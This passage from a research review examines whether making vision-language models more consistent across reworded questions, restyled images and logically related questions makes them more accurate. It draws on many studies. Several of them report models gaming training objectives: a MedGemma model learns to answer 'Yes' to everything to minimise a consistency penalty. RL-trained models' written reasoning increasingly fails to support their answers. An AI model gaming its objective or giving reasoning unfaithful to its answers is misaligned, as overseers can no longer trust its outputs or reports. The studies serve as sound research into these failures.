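If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and blurring the image lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 80%, the sensitivity is 0.09. If the probability falls only to 90%, the sensitivity is 0.02. The study calls an answer insensitive if its sensitivity is below 0.05. It tested six models on three benchmarks, and between 40% and 97% of answers were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

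Across all six models, the least sensitive answers were wrong about 1.7 times as often as the most sensitive ones on POPE, the yes/no benchmark about objects, but about equally often on MMVP, which tests basic visual details. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of answers and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive.

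Sensitivity therefore isn't a general substitute for consistency or confidence. The model's own probability for its answer was the best predictor of correctness in 10 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs. In seven of the other eight, the best predictor was a combination of measures that included sensitivity. The study's strongest results came from a different benchmark, MMStar, where sensitivity predicted Qwen2.5-VL-32B's correctness on science questions with an AUROC of 0.87, though that figure is based on 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on maths questions, the relation was reversed.

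Also, some of these insensitive answers probably used information from the picture. The study argues that the blur was strong enough because a simple classifier could detect it from the output of each model's image-processing part 72% to 79% of the time. But a detectable blur doesn't necessarily remove the information needed to answer the question. A blurred bus may still look like a bus, and a model can sometimes infer what is in the blurred area from the rest of the scene. When the study blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of insensitive answers fell from about 42% to 6%, so most of those answers did depend on the picture in some way.

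### Changes that should alter the answer

Stability is desirable only when a change is irrelevant to the question. As in the equivariance tests for charts, some changes should alter the answer, such as replacing "left" with "right" or removing the object the question is about. A model that gives the same answer before and after such a change is wrong on at least one version.

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) tested this with pairs of opposite statements about the same picture, such as "The red car is left of the blue truck" and the same sentence with "right". The model had to reply "TRUE" or "FALSE" to each. LLaVA-1.5 changed its verdict for only 1.2% of the pairs and Qwen-VL-chat for 3.1%. LLaVA-1.5 also agreed with 78% of a set of plainly false statements, and Qwen-VL-chat with 75%. One of these statements put a couch above a teddy bear.

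A model that accepts both statements in every pair is right exactly half the time, but it would score perfectly on a consistency test that only reworded each statement.

Both of Thube's models date from 2023, and newer ones do better. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) swapped the object being asked about for a different one, so that the correct answer became "no". LLaVA-1.5 still said "yes" 63% of the time. The rate for newer open models ranged from 27% for Qwen3-VL-4B to 50% for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-VL-32B, though much larger than the 4B model, said "yes" more often, at 35%.

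These tests need to establish that the correct answer has changed, which is harder for photographs and X-rays than for opposite statements. When SAIL Lab swapped patients' X-rays for the 500 MIMIC-CXR questions, it could confirm from the available labels that the correct answer had changed for only 49 of them. The correct answer stayed the same for 97, and the labels were insufficient to tell for the other 354. On PadChest, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer after 77% of all swaps, but after 58% when swaps known to preserve the correct answer were excluded. Those excluded swaps, which gave the model no reason to change its answer, accounted for about 61% of its unchanged answers.

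## Does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

Consistent models could be more accurate because consistency improves accuracy, because accuracy limits how much answers can disagree, or because better training improves both. One way to find out is to make a model more consistent and check whether its accuracy rises. In most experiments that did this, accuracy rose far less than consistency. The largest gains came from methods that also gave the model correct answers or a more reliable source to copy.

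### Voting over variants

The simplest way to make a model consistent is to take its most common answer and use it for every variant. Take an imaginary model that answers three wordings of a question about each of two pictures:

| Correct answer | Original answers | After voting |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Roundabout, roundabout, crossroads | Roundabout, three times |
| Studio | Living room, living room, studio | Living room, three times |

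Voting raises pairwise consistency from 33% to 100%, but accuracy stays at 50% because voting corrects the error on one picture and removes the only right answer on the other.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right on each wording with probability p, independently. A vote over three wordings is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority of three independent answers is correct 65% of the time, but this falls to 35% if each has a 40% chance. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency on each item, so it raises overall accuracy only if the right answer is usually the most common one. That was true of the redrawn charts, where voting over eight drawings raised accuracy by about six points.

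The method of combining answers also matters. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares several methods on nine benchmarks, where average accuracy was 43.8% without combining. Of the four methods that combine complete answers, two lowered accuracy, to 40.9% and 38.9%, and two raised it, to 44.6% and 46.8%. Combining the probabilities of each word across variants did best, at 47.9%. But part of that gain came from two benchmarks where the original accuracy was zero, which suggests a problem with answer format.

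Voting among different models carries a similar risk. *Diversity Matters* (2026) warns that weaker models that make the same mistakes can outvote a stronger one.

### Training for agreement alone

A model can also become more consistent by ignoring the question. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B on yes/no questions about chest X-rays, each worded two ways. They penalised any difference between the model's probabilities for the two wordings. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which almost eliminated the penalty but reduced its accuracy to chance.

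They then added a second penalty for wrong answers, which requires an answer key. On 158 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%. On 250 questions from PadChest, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. With so few questions, both changes in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A lower flip rate also doesn't mean that a model is reading the X-rays better, since similar training of MedGemma increased the share of answers that stayed the same without the image.

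### Adjusting the model for each question

In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues adjust the model separately for each item, without using correct answers. The model answers every variant of the item. A program then groups answers with nearly the same spelling and picks the most common answer in the largest group. A few small updates to the model's weights make that answer more likely for all the variants and bring the model's word probabilities for the different variants closer together.

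They tested five open models on the three tasks from their earlier benchmark, MM-R3. The table shows two of the models:

| Model and task | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, reworded questions | 66% → 94% | 67% → 72% |
| Qwen2-VL, restyled images | 62% → 99% | 21% → 23% |
| Qwen2-VL, hidden objects | 35% → 99.5% | 29% → 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5, reworded questions | 49% → 79% | 36% → 40% |
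| LLaVA-1.5, restyled images | 19% → 34% | 10% → 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5, hidden objects | 66% → 72% | 16% → 31% |

Across 15 combinations of model and task, the median gain was about 28 points in consistency but only 1.5 points in accuracy. If consistency improved accuracy, larger gains in one should tend to come with larger gains in the other, but the correlation between them was about −0.14. This evidence is weak because the tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement, but it does not support a causal effect.

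One of their published examples is a real case of the studio problem. A model was shown a television studio in four artistic styles and described it as a studio in only one. After the updates, the model called it a living room in all four.

A separate test on LLaVA-NeXT suggests that most of the gain in accuracy comes from voting on a common answer. When Chou and colleagues only made the model's probabilities more similar, without choosing a common answer, consistency on hidden objects rose from 31% to 56% but accuracy fell from 33% to 28%. On reworded questions, accuracy fell by two points and consistency hardly changed. When they used only the most common answer as a target, consistency on reworded questions rose from 52% to 86% and accuracy rose from 61% to 67%.

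They also compared their method with ordinary training on labelled examples. On hidden objects, LLaVA-1.5 reached similar consistency with both methods, 75% with labels and 72% without. But its accuracy was 64% with labels and only 31% without, so most of the gain from labelled training can't be credited to consistency.

### Correcting one answer with another

Different questions about the same picture can provide more information than rewordings, because a confident answer to one can correct a doubtful answer to another. Mitchell and colleagues used this idea in a 2022 system called ConCoRD. In one of their text-only examples, the model's top answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. One city can't be the capital of both countries, so ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second-ranked answer.

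For each question about a picture, ConCoRD takes the model's two most likely answers. A separate language model predicts which answers imply or contradict each other, and a solver chooses the combination that best fits both these predictions and the first model's probabilities. On ConVQA, this raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% for LXMERT and from 78.4% to 80.4% for ViLT, another early model. Choosing the right answer whenever it was among the top two would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

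The method needs correct answers only to tune two settings, but it also gets outside knowledge from the language model that checks for contradictions. Greater consistency didn't always improve accuracy. In a text-only test, Mitchell and colleagues replaced that model's judgements with logical rules collected by people. For the smaller of two question-answering models, consistency rose from 92.0% to 93.4%, but the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, fell from 0.914 to 0.862.

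Removing contradictions without knowing which answer is wrong can be much more harmful. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, compared simple ways of removing contradictions from LXMERT's yes/no answers with a method that trains the model to avoid them:

| Method | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2% | 75.1% |
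| Flip the first answer in each contradiction | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Flip the second answer in each contradiction | 87.6% | 65.8% |
| Train with a penalty for contradictions | 78.8% | 75.2% |

Flipping the second answer made the model much more consistent but lowered its accuracy by nine points, because the second answer was often right. Flipping the first answer even lowered consistency, probably because the new answer often contradicted the answer to another question.

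The training method uses correct answers and adds a penalty when the model accepts one fact but rejects another that follows from it. For example, if a horse is white, it isn't brown. If π₁ is the model's probability for "white" when asked the horse's colour, and π₂ is its probability for "no" when asked whether the horse is brown, the penalty is

−(1 − π₂) log(1 − π₁) − π₁ log π₂.

Suppose the horse is white, and the model gives "white" a probability of 0.9 but "no" only 0.2. The penalty is 3.29. Raising the probability of "no" to 0.9 reduces it to 0.33, but lowering the probability of "white" to 0.1 reduces it to 0.25. The penalty is therefore slightly lower if the model abandons the right answer, and only the ordinary training on correct answers prevents this. When Tascon-Morales and colleagues gave the penalty more weight, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while consistency kept rising.

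This experiment is one of the cleanest tests of how consistency affects accuracy, because the comparison model was trained the same way but without the penalty. With the penalty, LXMERT's accuracy rose by 0.07 points, less than the variation between training runs. A medical model's accuracy on questions about eye scans rose from 81.2% to 83.6%, and its consistency rose from 90.0% to 95.8%. The accuracy gain is larger than the variation between runs, but the penalty also gave the model information about how the questions were logically related.

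### Learning from the model's more reliable answers

Agreement is more useful as a training signal when one answer is more reliable than the other. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' long descriptions include details that aren't in the image, but that the same models often answer correctly when asked about those details directly. For example, LLaVA-1.5 described a potted plant that wasn't there, then answered "No" when asked whether the image contained one.

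In this method, the model writes three descriptions of a picture and then answers a yes/no question about each object it mentioned. In each training pair, the preferred description is the one that gets fewer "no" answers. For training on questions, the model writes a description before answering. GPT-4 turns the claims in the description and the answer into yes/no questions, but the model being trained still answers them. The method does not use known correct answers.

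A hand check found that LLaVA-1.5's "no" answers were right 94% of the time for questions about whether an object was present, but only 77% of the time for questions about how objects were related. Training reduced the share of the model's descriptions that contained invented objects from 36.4% to 10.3%. Its accuracy on the yes/no questions in AMBER, a benchmark for such errors, rose from 72.0% to 80.4%, and its score on the broader MMBench rose from 62.5% to 64.2%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained four points on the AMBER questions but almost nothing on MMBench.

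Part of the gain on AMBER may come from models answering "no" more often. The correct answer to AMBER's questions about whether an object is present is always "no", and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on them rose from about 72% to 92%. On questions about relations, its published precision and recall imply that it answered "no" about 16% less often than it should have before training, and 59% more often than it should have afterwards. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. However, LLaVA-NeXT improved on relations as well, so a shift towards "no" doesn't always reduce accuracy.

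Counting "no" answers also favours descriptions that mention fewer things. When Han and colleagues required the preferred description to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 57.8% of the objects in the pictures, compared with 50.2% without this requirement. But 25.9% of its descriptions included invented objects, compared with 10.3% without it.

### Rewarding agreement and accuracy together

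The largest joint gains in consistency and accuracy come from *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, which uses reinforcement learning, training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of logically equivalent questions about 5,000 photographs, along with the answers. For example, if a batter has already hit the ball, it should be flying away from the batter. The model being trained received 1 point for matching GPT-4.1's answer and 0.5 for being consistent across the pair.

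| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Consistent pairs | Both answers right | Accuracy on V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Both rewards | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Consistency reward only | 67.1% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| Smaller consistency reward (0.3) | 67.4% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Different training examples | 49.9% | 41.7% | 75.4% |

The third row is weaker evidence than it appears that consistency alone improves accuracy, because the consistency reward in this study depends on an answer key. A pair counts as consistent if both answers match GPT-4.1's or neither does, so two wrong answers earn as much of this reward as two right ones. The training probably improved accuracy because the untrained model was right on both questions far more often than it was wrong on both, so training mostly reinforced right answers.

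Learning the expected answer format may also explain some of the improvement. Most of the questions offer two options, so guessing should get both answers right in about a quarter of the pairs. LLaVA-1.6-7B got both right in only 3.7%, which suggests that the grading program rejected many answers because of their format.

V*Bench, a separate benchmark, tests whether the gains carry over to other questions. A model trained with the consistency reward alone had 75.5% accuracy on it, almost the same as one trained on examples from a different dataset. Ordinary training on GPT-4.1's answers, without reinforcement learning, raised consistency on the paired questions to 72.6% and the share of pairs with both answers right to 67.0%, but lowered accuracy on V*Bench to 57.7%.

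The study has no run with only the accuracy reward, so its results don't show how much consistency added. The closest comparison is between consistency rewards of 0.3 and 0.5. The larger reward increased the share of pairs with both answers right by 4.2 points and accuracy on V*Bench by 4.0 points, or about eight of its 191 questions.

### When accuracy rises and consistency falls

Training a model for accuracy can also make its written reasoning less consistent with its answers. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations, rewarding correct answers. They then measured whether the model's written reasoning supported its final answer, which is a different kind of consistency from agreement across variants. Accuracy generally rose during training, but the reasoning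 supported the answer less and less often.

The researchers also tested robustness by adding a caption that suggested a wrong answer. The picture and the correct answer stayed the same, so a robust model should have ignored the caption, but accuracy dropped sharply in the open models tested. Training on examples with both true and false captions brought accuracy with misleading captions close to its normal level, but the models' reasoning still became less consistent with their answers.

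The two kinds of consistency can conflict. When Zhao and colleagues started a model's reasoning with a false statement, some models still gave the right answer because they ignored the reasoning they had just written. The models whose answers were most robust also contradicted their own reasoning most often. Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on both measures, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

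Rewarding the model only when its answer was right and matched its reasoning kept its answers and reasoning consistent. But when the training examples also included captions, the model learned to rely on the true captions instead of checking them against the picture. Results also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data. This variation is a reason for caution about small gains from a single run, including the four-point gain from a larger consistency reward.
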